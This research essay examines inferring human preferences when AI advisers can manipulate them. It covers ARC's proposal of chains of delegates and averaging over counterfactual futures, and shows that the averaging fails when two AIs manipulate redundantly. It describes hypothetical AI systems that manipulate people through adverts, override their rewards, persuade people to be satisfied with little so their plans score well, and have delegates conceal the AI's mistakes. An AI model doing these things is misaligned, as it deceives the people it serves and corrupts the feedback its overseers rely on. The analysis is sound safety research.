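# Inferring human preferences from counterfactuals when several AI systems may manipulate the person

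## Learning what a person wants when advice can change it

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The system infers what a person wants, using evidence such as what they choose, say or approve of, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers fixed in advance. The approach appeals to researchers because goals written by hand tend to leave something out, and a capable system will pursue the written goal anyway.

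An AI that advises a person also affects the evidence it uses to learn what that person wants. If it talks them into wanting something easy to deliver, their later choices will seem to confirm that they wanted it. If several AI systems advise the same person, each affects the evidence that the others use. The Alignment Research Center proposed judging outcomes by the views of many of the person's possible future selves. Another approach, assistance games, models an AI and a person who share a reward that only the person knows.

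### From behaviour to preferences

The best-developed form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest published application they know of is route choice in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

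The same inference works for one driver. Suppose the highway to her office takes 30 minutes and the coast road takes 40. If she keeps taking the coast road, the scenery must be worth at least ten minutes to her. Real people are less consistent, so most methods assume noisy rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's total value, including later consequences, and σ is the amount of noise. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is then the difference in their values divided by σ, so choices reveal only differences in value, not absolute levels.

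The inference about the driver also assumed that she knew how long each road takes. Without that assumption, her choices are not enough to separate what she wants from what she believes. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with ten situations and three actions has 321 unknowns in its preferences, beliefs and discounting of the future, but behaviour provides only 20 numbers for estimating them. Researchers therefore make an assumption about either preferences or beliefs. In a study of professional tennis servers, the researchers could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win the game, so they estimated the players' beliefs. Economists more often make the assumption about beliefs instead, and suppose that people's expectations match the real probabilities.

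Both shortcuts are a problem when the person has an adviser. If people's expectations were always right, advice would be pointless, and it is unsafe to take the reward as given when the adviser can change the person's tastes.

### Three things advice can do

Suppose the driver has always taken the highway. Then her navigation app recommends the coast road, and she takes it every day from then on. There are at least three explanations.

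The advice may have informed her, if she liked the scenery all along but thought the coast road took 55 minutes. It may have revealed an existing preference, if she knew the driving time and liked the scenery but chose her route out of habit and never compared the two roads until the app prompted her to. Or it may have changed what she wants, perhaps because she came to like the sea after weeks of seeing photographs of it.

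Some invented numbers show how completely these explanations can coincide. Suppose a route's value is what its scenery is worth to her, in minutes, minus its travel time. The highway takes 30 minutes and has no scenery, so its value is always −30.

| What the advice did | Coast road before the advice | Coast road after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Informed her | −55 + 15 = −40 | −40 + 15 = −25 |
| Revealed a preference | −40 + 15 = −25, but she never made the comparison | −40 + 15 = −25 |
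| Changed a preference | −40 + 5 = −35 | −40 + 15 = −25 |

In every row, she takes the highway before the advice and the coast road after it. The right-hand column is also the same in every row, so watching her for another year would not show which explanation is correct. The explanations differ only about the past. In the first two rows, scenery was always worth 15 minutes to her, while in the third it was worth 5 until the app changed her preference. An AI meant to serve the driver as she was before the advice needs to know how much she valued scenery then, which it can no longer infer from her present behaviour.

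### What counts as manipulation

Changing someone's preferences is not always wrong, as when a friend takes the driver along the coast every Sunday until she loves it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed attempts to define manipulation and found that they rely on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One can check for this incentive by looking for a path on a causal diagram from the system's actions to its reward through the person's state of mind. Intent is a stronger condition, because a system may never learn to exploit an incentive. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as the product of planning towards some objective, but they make no claim about machine minds. Covertness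 is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Under one definition of harm they discuss, a system harms a person if the person would have been better off on balance had the system not acted.

None of the four is settled. An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, since the system may not act on it, and it is not strictly necessary, since a system behaving at random could manipulate someone by accident. A definition that leaves out intent would count such accidents as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably required because, in their view, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The researchers leave open what the person has to be unaware of, which could be the system's decision procedure, its training or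 its existence.

Harm is the most contentious part of defining manipulation, because someone has to decide which changes are bad. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and it is unclear whether that counts as manipulation. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulative, but by that definition a tutoring program manipulates its pupils when it changes what they believe about mathematics. Manipulation also doesn't require lying, since someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real, recent crashes.

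A workable definition of manipulation by an AI adviser is influence chosen for its effect on a person's preferences or beliefs, by means the person would not endorse if they understood them. This definition includes intent and most of covertness, and it needs no separate test of harm. Its weakness is that it relies on a judgment the person may never have made and that the manipulation itself may have altered.

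### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a good learning system cannot work out a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists do when several explanations fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p represents everything that turns wants into actions, including biases, mistakes and limited foresight. Together they produce the person's policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann then consider the easiest case for the AI, in which it knows π perfectly and has to recover R.

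Their first result is that any reward function whatever fits the policy, given a suitable planner. That is not very surprising, since they have assumed nothing about how rational the person is. The second step is to prefer simple pairs of planner and reward, where the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This turns out to favour absurd pairs. Three of them take almost no work to build once one has the policy:

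- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants to do precisely what they do at each moment, and the planner is perfectly rational about it.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and the planner reliably picks the worst option.

In a talk on the result, Armstrong explained the second in plain language. The simplest explanations of human behaviour, he said, tend to be ones in which humans are fully rational and every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available. A sensible account of a person has to be more complicated, because it must specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for a bottle of wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate.

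The fourth problem is the most troubling for anyone who wants to build an AI that acts on the preferences it infers. Reversing both parts of the sensible pair (p, R) describes a person who wants the opposite of R and is systematically bad at getting it. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and is almost equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and calls his bet. She may want the money and judge by her cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. In this hand the two goals are opposites, and both lead her to call.

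The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible pairs are more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. They show that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational. But an intricate account could still be the shortest way of generating intricate behaviour, in which case a preference for simplicity might find it. They would reply that the sensible pair contains a detailed map of the person's biases, which cannot be read off the policy in any simple way. This seems plausible, though nobody has proved it. The reversed pair is enough to cause trouble even if the conjecture is false. It matters a great deal whether an AI sets out to maximise R or its opposite, whereas the choice between two scientific theories hardly matters when they make identical predictions, as *Strong implication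 of preference uncertainty* points out.

Observing the person in more situations does not help either, although it can help with the ordinary ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two sufficiently different environments determine a reward function up to a constant, but results of that kind assume a known form of rationality. When the form of the person's irrationality is unknown, the absurd pairs fit every environment equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

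### When the AI overrides the person

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to describe an AI that interferes with the person it is learning from. At the start, the AI chooses either to leave the person alone or to flip a switch, after which the person acts as a perfect maximiser of a new reward function that the AI has picked. The switch could stand for anything from a manipulative advertisement to brain surgery.

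Behaviour after the switch has more than one explanation. The person may still be rational and now want the new thing, or they may still want what they always wanted and have been forced by the AI to act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann separate the two using regret, which is how much worse a course of action turns out than the best available alternative. An action by the AI overrides the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour scores badly by that function. The framework uses this test to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative ones.

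An AI that is unsure what the person wants can have a reason to flip the switch. Suppose it is 99 percent confident in the original reward function, under which the best possible result is worth 10. It gives the remaining 1 percent to the hypothesis that whatever the person pursues after the switch is what they truly want. The AI could pick a goal so easy to satisfy that pursuing it is worth 100 under this hypothesis. If pursuing that goal also yields 9.5 under the original reward function, flipping the switch has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10. These numbers are invented to illustrate the paper's inequality. If the person was less than fully rational to begin with, the AI gains even without this gamble, because it can replace their fallible decisions with better ones.

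Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition has no natural zero, so an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as having overridden them. Computing regret requires knowing the original reward function in advance.

### Comparing courses of events

Regret is a comparison between what happens if the AI does one thing and what happens if it does another. Such comparisons involve counterfactuals: what would have happened had some decision been different, with the rest of the situation specified. The standard notation is do(a), which means "set the decision to a". For the driver and her app, it gives two lines:

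do(a = recommend the coast road): she takes the coast road.
do(a = say nothing): she takes the highway.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain the operation using a model with one equation for each variable. One equation might determine what the app recommends, given the driver's profile, and another which road she takes, given the recommendation and her tastes. To apply do(a), one replaces the first equation with the constant a and leaves the second alone. This differs from observing a recommendation. If the app recommends the coast road mainly to people who already like the sea, those who receive the recommendation will take the coast road more often than others, even if the recommendation has no effect.

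Working out what this particular driver would have done takes extra work. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) describes the three steps of Judea Pearl's procedure: infer the hidden background facts from what actually happened, set the decision to its alternative value, and work out what follows. Here the hidden facts include the driver's tastes before the app gave any advice, so the first step requires some of the knowledge that value learning is meant to produce.

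Still, the comparison can reveal things that her actual behaviour does not. The two lines above show only that the recommendation made a difference, which all three explanations predict. But the explanations differ on what she would have done if the app had acted differently. If it had just asked her to compare the two roads, she would have switched only if habit was holding her back. If it had just stated the correct driving time, she would have switched if she was misinformed, but stayed on the highway if she did not yet care for scenery.

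This still relies on the normative assumption that she chooses sensibly given what she wants and believes. A driver who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule could respond to each of those messages just as she does. If we grant some such assumption, can comparing different courses of events recover the preferences that influence has hidden?

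## ARC's proposal: average over possible future selves

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment, has suggested a way to use such comparisons. It appears in two appendices of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote for ARC in December 2021. One appendix explains how a person could rely on their future selves to judge what an AI should do. The other addresses the danger that someone manipulates those future selves. It proposes asking what the person would have come to want under many different courses of events and averaging the answers, so that a single manipulated answer has little effect.

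ARC presented this as an unfinished design. It wanted to show that solving its report's main problem, how to get honest answers from an AI, might be enough to make a powerful AI safe to use.

### Questions the AI can answer

In the report's running example, an AI guards a vault where the owner keeps a diamond and watches it through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. An AI that predicts events well might know this while the owner sees nothing wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report what it knows instead of what a human would conclude from the video. ARC had not solved this problem, but its scheme for judging outcomes assumes a solution.

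It assumes a modest solution, which ARC calls narrow elicitation. The AI has to answer questions that the person already understands and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. It does not have to teach the person new concepts or settle borderline cases. Suppose the AI predicts a video in which the person looks healthy and happy next week. The ordinary explanation is that they are, but an actor might have taken their place, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. In either case, narrow elicitation should reveal that the ordinary explanation is false, even if the AI cannot describe what happened instead.

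It reveals much less when the person had no explanation to begin with. In ARC's example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if tiny machines in his brain made him say it, ARC would accept "randomness" as the AI's explanation, because Alice never expected a better one. But if she asks him for the capital of France, she assumes he says "Paris" because he learned it at school. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such facts, the AI would be wrong to confirm her assumption.

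But a lot of manipulation resembles the random number. People rarely know why one conversation changed their mind and another didn't, so carefully planned influence looks to them like chance. ARC mentions two cases that narrow elicitation does not detect: someone talking a person into a position they wouldn't really endorse, and a virus that changes a person's long-term values while causing few short-term symptoms.

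A more ambitious form of ELK could tell people when something they would disapprove of is influencing their decisions. ARC doubted that the methods in its report could achieve this, so it looked for a scheme that would work even if nobody identified the manipulation.

### Choosing who decides

Even with an honest AI available, a person cannot rely on asking it how good an action's consequences would be, because narrow elicitation does not cover that question and the person might not understand the answer. For example, whether an alien form of life matters morally could depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

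ARC turned to indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal by what people would conclude after reflection rather than by listing their current values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise, although he did not consider the result an adequate solution to controlling AI.

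He explained the change in the comments under *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the post that announced the ELK report. The 2012 definition was essentially code that would output the utility of a world if it ran for an extremely long time. An AI might be able to gain power but not to reason about anything so abstract. The definition also relied on the decisions of hypothetical people who might be very unlike real ones. In the newer version, the AI mostly has to make easy predictions about people in the real world.

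The newer version starts from the premise that almost anyone can tell whether the next 24 hours went well for them, even if they have no idea what the world should look like in a thousand years. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts two versions of the person tomorrow, one for each choice. By questioning the AI, the person learns that one version has missed a meal. Other things being equal, they would prefer to leave their decisions to the version who has eaten. That version becomes their delegate, a possible future person whom they trust to evaluate outcomes.

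ARC then repeats the choice:

1. The person looks across all the courses of events that the AI is considering and picks the delegate whose decisions they would trust most. Call this delegate H1.
2. H1 picks a delegate in the same way, H2. Since H1 does not exist yet, the AI predicts whom H1 would pick.
3. H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

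Delegates are usually later versions of the same person, but they can be someone else if the person is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. Early delegates judge everyday matters, such as meals and locked doors. Later delegates have had years to learn and to argue with each other, so they may have informed opinions about the distant future. The person today has no such opinions but can defer to theirs through a series of choices, each of which seemed sensible to the person who made it.

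This version is simplified. The AI cannot be certain what will follow from its actions, so each delegate has to choose a probability distribution over successors, and someone has to decide how to combine the successors' views when they disagree. ARC considers this difficult but solvable. A delegate might also discover that the AI has no way to get them food for the night and wish it had acted differently a week earlier. The AI should take that complaint into account now, while it can still act on it, and ARC admits that this makes the procedure considerably more complicated.

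### Errors along the chain

A long chain gives small mistakes many chances to occur. Suppose each delegate has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a successor whose judgment is seriously worse, and suppose that nobody later in the chain corrects the mistake. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If each step lasts a day, 1,000 steps take less than three years. Keeping the risk below 5 percent over the same period would require an error rate of about 0.005 percent per step. (These rates are only illustrations, as the ELK report contains no estimate.)

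ARC replies that people already run this risk. What someone does today affects what kind of person they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on this "bucket brigade". The scheme adds an AI that finds out what they want and acts on it, but leaves them free to change as slowly and carefully as they would have without it. ARC claims that whether the chain leads anywhere good is basically the same question with or without the AI, but does not claim that it will.

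That is a reasonable answer to accidental errors. The 63 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for those, because people often notice their mistakes and change course. But ordinary life doesn't involve searching through thousands of possible tomorrows for the one a person likes best, and such a search is likely to turn up some that the person likes because they have misjudged them. ARC raises a version of this problem in a footnote and suggests choosing a range of delegates whenever a single favourite is unusually likely to decide badly. A manipulator makes the problem worse because it will look for the errors that delegates fail to notice, so a fixed error rate no longer describes the risk.

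### What the scheme takes for granted

ARC lists four further assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep its options open.
- People are content for AI systems to do the basics and otherwise wait until humans have worked out what is good. Doing the basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources.
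- The AI can reason about what people want, and what they will say in future, at least as well as the report's own arguments require.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

Christiano calls the first two "strategy stealing". The idea is that an AI working for people can gain influence about as effectively as one with other goals, by using the same strategies, and keep it until people know what to do with it.

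Strategy stealing also explains why ARC is not too worried about predicting the opinions of people in the distant future. The AI does not need to know those opinions in detail, only to recognise that future people will be unhappy if they end up with no power, whatever else they want. An AI pursuing its own goals would have to think along similar lines, because it would be gathering resources for future copies of itself. One commenter answering the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* would also be happy with an AI that gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want while keeping their options open.

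Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment research, was less confident about the predictions. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, he pointed out that the chain might lead to a delegate in a strange and very improbable world. An AI can become powerful by predicting likely futures, so it may never learn to predict that delegate. Christiano answered that he had in mind delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, and are ideally indistinguishable from them. This makes the AI's task easier, but it also means that the delegates are exposed to advertisements and persuasive strangers, as people ordinarily are.

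### The paperclip advertisement

ARC imagines a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. The marketer picks a ten-second advertisement for a person to watch. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them.

The chain of delegates doesn't prevent this. The person eats and sleeps as usual the day after the advertisement and every day that follows. An observer who examined all five years of the person's thinking might find nothing wrong with it. If the AI then judges outcomes by the person's considered opinion, a future full of paperclips counts as excellent, so the AI should help bring it about and has no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

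ARC's proposal relies on the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless somebody is aiming for it. Most advertisements do not turn people into paperclip enthusiasts, so the marketer had to select one very carefully. Before watching anything, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements they could see, because they don't know how any of them would affect their values. They would be equally willing to delegate to each of the later selves who could result, and nearly all of those selves would think the paperclip future is pretty bad.

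So the AI should consult all of them. ARC describes the averaging only in words, but one way to reconstruct it as a formula is:

U(x) = E[u_H(a)(x)]

Here x is the outcome the AI is evaluating, and a is one of the actions whose results look equally good to the person now. H(a) is the person who would exist later if the AI took action a, and u_H(a)(x) is the rating that person would give x. E is the average over all such actions.

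Suppose the AI itself is choosing among 1,000 advertisements, one of which converts the viewer. Ratings run from 0 to 1. The second row of the table shows, for comparison, a future in which people keep their resources and decide later how to use them.

| Outcome | Rating by the converted viewer | Rating by each of the other 999 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes into paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
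| People keep their resources | 0 | 0.8 | 0.799 |

If the AI shows the advertisement that converts people, the actual viewer will rate the paperclip future at 1. An AI that used only that rating would start making paperclips. The average rating is 0.001, so an AI that follows the averaging rule would not make them. The average is also the same whichever advertisement the AI shows, so the AI cannot raise it by converting the viewer.

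This can succeed even if nobody understands how the advertisement works or knows that there was any manipulation. That is its advantage over narrow elicitation, which depends on the person having some idea of what to ask. The comparison also reveals some of what the influence had hidden, because the actual viewer's enthusiasm for paperclips looks like a preference they have always had until one sees that 999 other versions of them do not share it.

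The rule depends on several conditions, including a common limit on the ratings. If the converted viewer could rate the paperclip future at 1,000, its average would be 1 and the rule would choose it. An improbable hypothesis with a huge payoff had the same effect in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix.

Manipulation also has to be rare among the alternatives. If 600 of the 1,000 advertisements converted the viewer, the paperclip future would score 0.6 and the other future 0.32, so paperclips would count as what the person really wants. An AI that drew up its own list of candidates could arrange this by filling the list with paperclip advertisements. ARC recognises the related problem that the average can mislead when normal conditions are unusual among the possibilities.

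The result also depends on what the AI varies. In his exchange with Wei Dai under *ARC's first technical report*, Christiano explained that he meant the different advertisements the AI had considered before it settled on the one for paperclips. Comparing AIs with different values, which he did not intend, would be much less useful because each AI might manipulate the viewer towards its own goal. If the marketer is someone other than the AI, the AI also has to work out what the marketer's alternatives were, and a second manipulator pushing in the same direction can remove the disagreement that the average relies on.

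### Judging a world from outside

The AI could also cheat by manipulating the people who live with the results of its plans. ARC wants the AI to gain influence that people can use later, and the natural way to check whether a plan worked is to ask those people how satisfied they are. But gaining influence may involve making money in a competitive economy, which is hard, and it might be much easier to persuade people to be satisfied with very little.

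For this reason, ARC separates the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. Suppose one plan builds up substantial resources, and the people who live with the result rate their world at 0.7. Under a second plan, the AI acquires almost nothing but convinces everyone that they need almost nothing, and they rate their world at 0.95. If each world's inhabitants do the rating, the AI should choose the second plan. ARC would instead have a delegate from some other course of events rate both worlds. The delegate learns from the AI that people under the second plan have few resources and few choices left, and might give that world 0.2, so making its inhabitants easier to please no longer raises its rating.

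The delegate learns about the other worlds by questioning the present AI about its predictions. The owner of the vault would do the same before approving an action, so this requires no ability beyond ELK. ARC calls this a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018 to stop a system from gaining by corrupting its own feedback.

Separation alone doesn't protect the evaluator, who might have watched the paperclip advertisement, so the scheme also needs the averaging rule. ARC acknowledges that the evaluator may also have different preferences from anyone in the world they are evaluating. It is unclear whose preferences should count then.

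Delegates may also be unwilling to report the AI's past mistakes. Suppose a delegate realises that the AI made a serious mistake years ago. They may prefer to say they are satisfied, because if they report the mistake, the AI will act differently at the start and the life they are living will never happen.

### What ARC did next

In 2021, ARC called averaging its best guess for dealing with subtle manipulation, and said that formalizing it would involve many complications. One concern was that the AI might be unable to answer the necessary counterfactual questions. This is fairly easy for an AI that chooses by listing its possible actions and predicting each one's consequences. It is much harder when the AI is reasoning about others who are weighing their own options, including future copies of itself. ARC thought this could well remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow elicitation.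 It hoped to return to the whole topic in later articles.

Jacob Hilton's October 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, still treats ELK as one of two central problems. But he reports that ARC has abandoned most of the 2021 report's approaches to it, and he does not list the scheme of delegates and averages among the subproblems. The work he describes instead aims to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does.

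The same is true of more recent plans. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes to use facts about what a model has learned to estimate the probability that it will fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower that estimate. Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend most of the next six months finding explanations of this kind and using them to detect and correct misalignment. ARC's home page still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, but ARC does not seem to have published a formal version of the averaging rule or any test of it. The current research could eventually supply the honest answers the rule needs, but someone would still have to work out which alternatives to average over.

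## Why varying one AI's decision fails when two AIs manipulate

The obvious alternatives to average over are the options the manipulator was choosing between, such as the 1,000 advertisements in the paperclip example. This comparison is a single-decision counterfactual, because it varies one AI's decision and leaves the other AIs as they are.

Christiano pointed out that varying one AI's decision fails when a second AI is also trying to manipulate the person. Suppose that whenever one AI fails, the other succeeds. Changing either AI's decision alone then doesn't change what the person ends up wanting, so the preferences being averaged show no disagreement. Christiano hoped to avoid this problem by varying all the AIs' decisions together.

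### Different options or different values

He made this remark in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, replying to a question from Wei Dai about a more exotic danger. Wei Dai imagined that in most possible worlds, AIs that do not share human goals would negotiate a merger and adopt a weighted average of their own goals. Most of the advertisements that possible versions of a person might see would then promote the merged goal, so averaging over those versions would not filter it out. Using such a filter would even give the AIs another reason to merge.

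Christiano replied that two AIs could cause the same problem, and that it wasn't too exotic to expect many manipulators to push a person in the same direction. He later added a correction, because Wei Dai had been comparing AIs with different values, while Christiano meant to compare the options that one AI had considered. Wei Dai then noted on his own comment that he had misunderstood the proposal.

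Values are the wrong thing to vary. Suppose somebody might have built any of ten AIs, each with its own goal, such as making paperclips or making staples, and each able to find an advertisement that converts the viewer to that goal. Comparing them gives ten versions of the viewer with ten different preferences. If each version rates its own goal at 1 and everything else at 0, every goal averages 0.1, and a future in which people keep their resources gets 0. A viewer with quite different tastes would have given the same ten answers, so we can't learn anything about this viewer from them, even though no two versions agree. If the ten AIs merged, all ten versions would want the merged goal, which would score 1 and be just as uninformative.

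Varying one AI's options avoids this, because most of the advertisements it rejected would have left the viewer's values alone.

That answers Wei Dai's question as he first asked it, because a bargain between possible AIs doesn't affect which advertisements one actual AI considered. It doesn't help when two AIs in the same world manipulate the same person.

### Two advertisements that both work

Suppose a person uses a video app and a shopping app. An AI runs each app and picks one advertisement for the person to watch. Of the advertisements available to each app, one in 1,000 would turn the person into a paperclip enthusiast, and the rest would have no lasting effect. A third AI, the assistant, works for the person and follows ARC's averaging rule. To find out what the person really wants, it replaces the video app's advertisement with one drawn at random and predicts the result. (The apps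 and all the numbers here are invented.)

If the video app were the only manipulator, the person would become an enthusiast with probability 0.001, and the assistant would rightly ignore the paperclips.

Now suppose both apps optimize for paperclips, and each shows an advertisement that would turn the person into a paperclip enthusiast on its own. If the assistant redraws only the video app's advertisement, the shopping app's advertisement still always converts the person. The same is true if it redraws only the shopping app's. However many times the assistant redraws one advertisement at a time, it never finds a version of the person who is indifferent to paperclips.

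Under the averaging rule, with the ratings used earlier, the paperclip future averaged only 0.001 when there was one manipulator. With two, it averages 1 and the future in which people keep their resources averages 0, so the assistant starts making paperclips.

The rule can fail even if the second manipulator fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose the shopping app's advertisement converts the person with probability r. After the assistant redraws the video app's advertisement, the person becomes an enthusiast with probability q = 0.001 + 0.999r. The paperclip future then has an average rating of q, and the other future has one of 0.8 × (1 − q), because an unconverted viewer rates it 0.8 and a converted viewer rates it 0. The paperclip future is rated higher once q exceeds 4/9, which happens when r is above about 44 percent.

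The rule can also fail when there are several weak manipulators. If six other apps each had an independent 10 percent chance of converting the person, at least one would succeed about 47 percent of the time, which is enough to make the rule wrongly favor paperclips. With five such apps, the figure is 41 percent and the rule would still be right. None of these apps would look very dangerous if the assistant examined it alone.

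### A manipulator that waits

Advertising costs money, so the shopping app might wait to see whether the video app succeeds and show its own converting advertisement only if the video app fails. The video app does succeed, so the shopping app does nothing, and someone reviewing what happened would see only one manipulator.

When the assistant redraws the video app's advertisement, the result depends on what it means to leave the shopping app as it is. The assistant could leave the app's rule in place, so that it responds to the video app's failure. Or it could hold the app to what it actually did, which was nothing. In the notation for setting a decision to a chosen value, the two possibilities are:

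do(video app = random advertisement): enthusiast with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.
do(video app = random advertisement, shopping app = idle): enthusiast with probability 0.001.

The standard procedure gives 1 because it leaves the shopping app's equation unchanged, including the instruction to step in. Getting 0.001 requires replacing that equation too, and the assistant would have to know that the shopping app was waiting to step in.

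The assistant can't avoid the problem by asking what would have happened if the video app had shown nothing, because the shopping app would have intervened then too. ARC distrusted the default course of events for a similar reason. *Eliciting latent knowledge* favours averaging across many situations, unless there is reason to think that one of them is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. It says that being the default is not such a reason, since other sophisticated adversaries may be manipulating people by default.

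Holding the shopping app at "idle" works well here but doesn't generalise. When both apps show converting advertisements, holding the shopping app to what it actually did leaves its advertisement in place, and the assistant again gets a probability of 1.

### Manipulators with different goals

So far both apps have promoted the same thing. Suppose instead the video app promotes paperclips and the shopping app promotes staples. The person sees the video app's advertisement first, then the shopping app's, and wants whatever the most recent converting advertisement promoted. Both apps have picked converting advertisements, so the person ends up wanting staples.

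| Advertisement the assistant redraws | Wants paperclips | Wants staples | Keeps original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The video app's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shopping app's | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |

The person's preferences now vary across counterfactuals, but the differences only separate one induced preference from another. The original preference has a probability of zero in every row. The assistant needs informative variation, meaning differences that help to separate the person's own preferences from induced ones.

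The last row is especially misleading because it is what the averaging rule would produce if it were working. One version of the person wants staples and 999 others disagree, so the assistant correctly concludes that an unusual advertisement caused the desire for staples. But the assistant would also wrongly conclude that the person really wants paperclips, and the near-unanimous vote would give it good reason to be confident.

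An assistant that reads the table carefully could notice that the person's deepest goals depend on which advertisement they saw last. Such a person is evidently easy to influence, so their love of paperclips may also be a result of influence. But even if the assistant suspects that this preference is artificial, it still doesn't know what the person wanted before.

### The same evidence from a person who likes paperclips

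When both apps push towards paperclips, the assistant doesn't even get a warning. Another person, who has always loved paperclips and would still love them after years of reflection, might see the same two advertisements. The assistant would redraw the video app's advertisement and predict a paperclip enthusiast, then redraw the shopping app's and predict one again. It would have the same evidence about someone who had no interest in paperclips until the apps intervened.

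What the person wants after watching the two advertisements is w = F(a, b, θ), where a and b are the advertisements and θ is what the person wanted originally. By assumption, a converting advertisement makes the person an enthusiast whatever θ was. Every single-decision counterfactual leaves one converting advertisement in place, so w doesn't depend on θ in any of them. If the assistant starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the person liked paperclips all along, it should still think so after a million redraws.

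The averaging rule gives a wrong answer about one of the two people, which is worse than leaving the question open. It counts agreement among the versions as evidence that the preference is the person's own. The versions agree completely in both cases, so the rule gives the same confident answer about both people.

The assistant can't tell from past records alone whether the advertisements manipulated the person, even if the person never bought or talked about paperclips before seeing them. Such records would be enough if the assistant only wanted to know the person's tastes last year. But ARC introduced its delegates to answer questions on which the person has no settled view today, and people often come to care about things for reasons they would endorse. As with the driver and the coast road, a change that follows advice need not be the result of manipulation.

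### The but-for test and redundant causes

Lawyers and philosophers have long known about a closely related problem in deciding whether one event caused another. People commonly ask whether the second event would have happened without the first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this "but-for" test perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, where courts decide who is responsible for an injury. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on the same idea in *Causation* (1973), that a cause makes things differ from what would have happened without it.

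A single-decision counterfactual is a but-for test of one AI's influence. The assistant checks whether the person would still be enthusiastic about paperclips without the video app's advertisement. If so, the test implies that the advertisement had no effect.

The test fails when an event has redundant causes, a well-known weakness that Lewis described in his *Postscripts to "Causation"*. Two events are redundant causes of a third if all three occur, either of the two would have been enough without the other, and the third would not have occurred without at least one of them. Lewis's clearest example is a firing squad. If eight people shoot a prisoner at once, the prisoner would still have died if any one of them had not fired. The two converting advertisements fit this definition.

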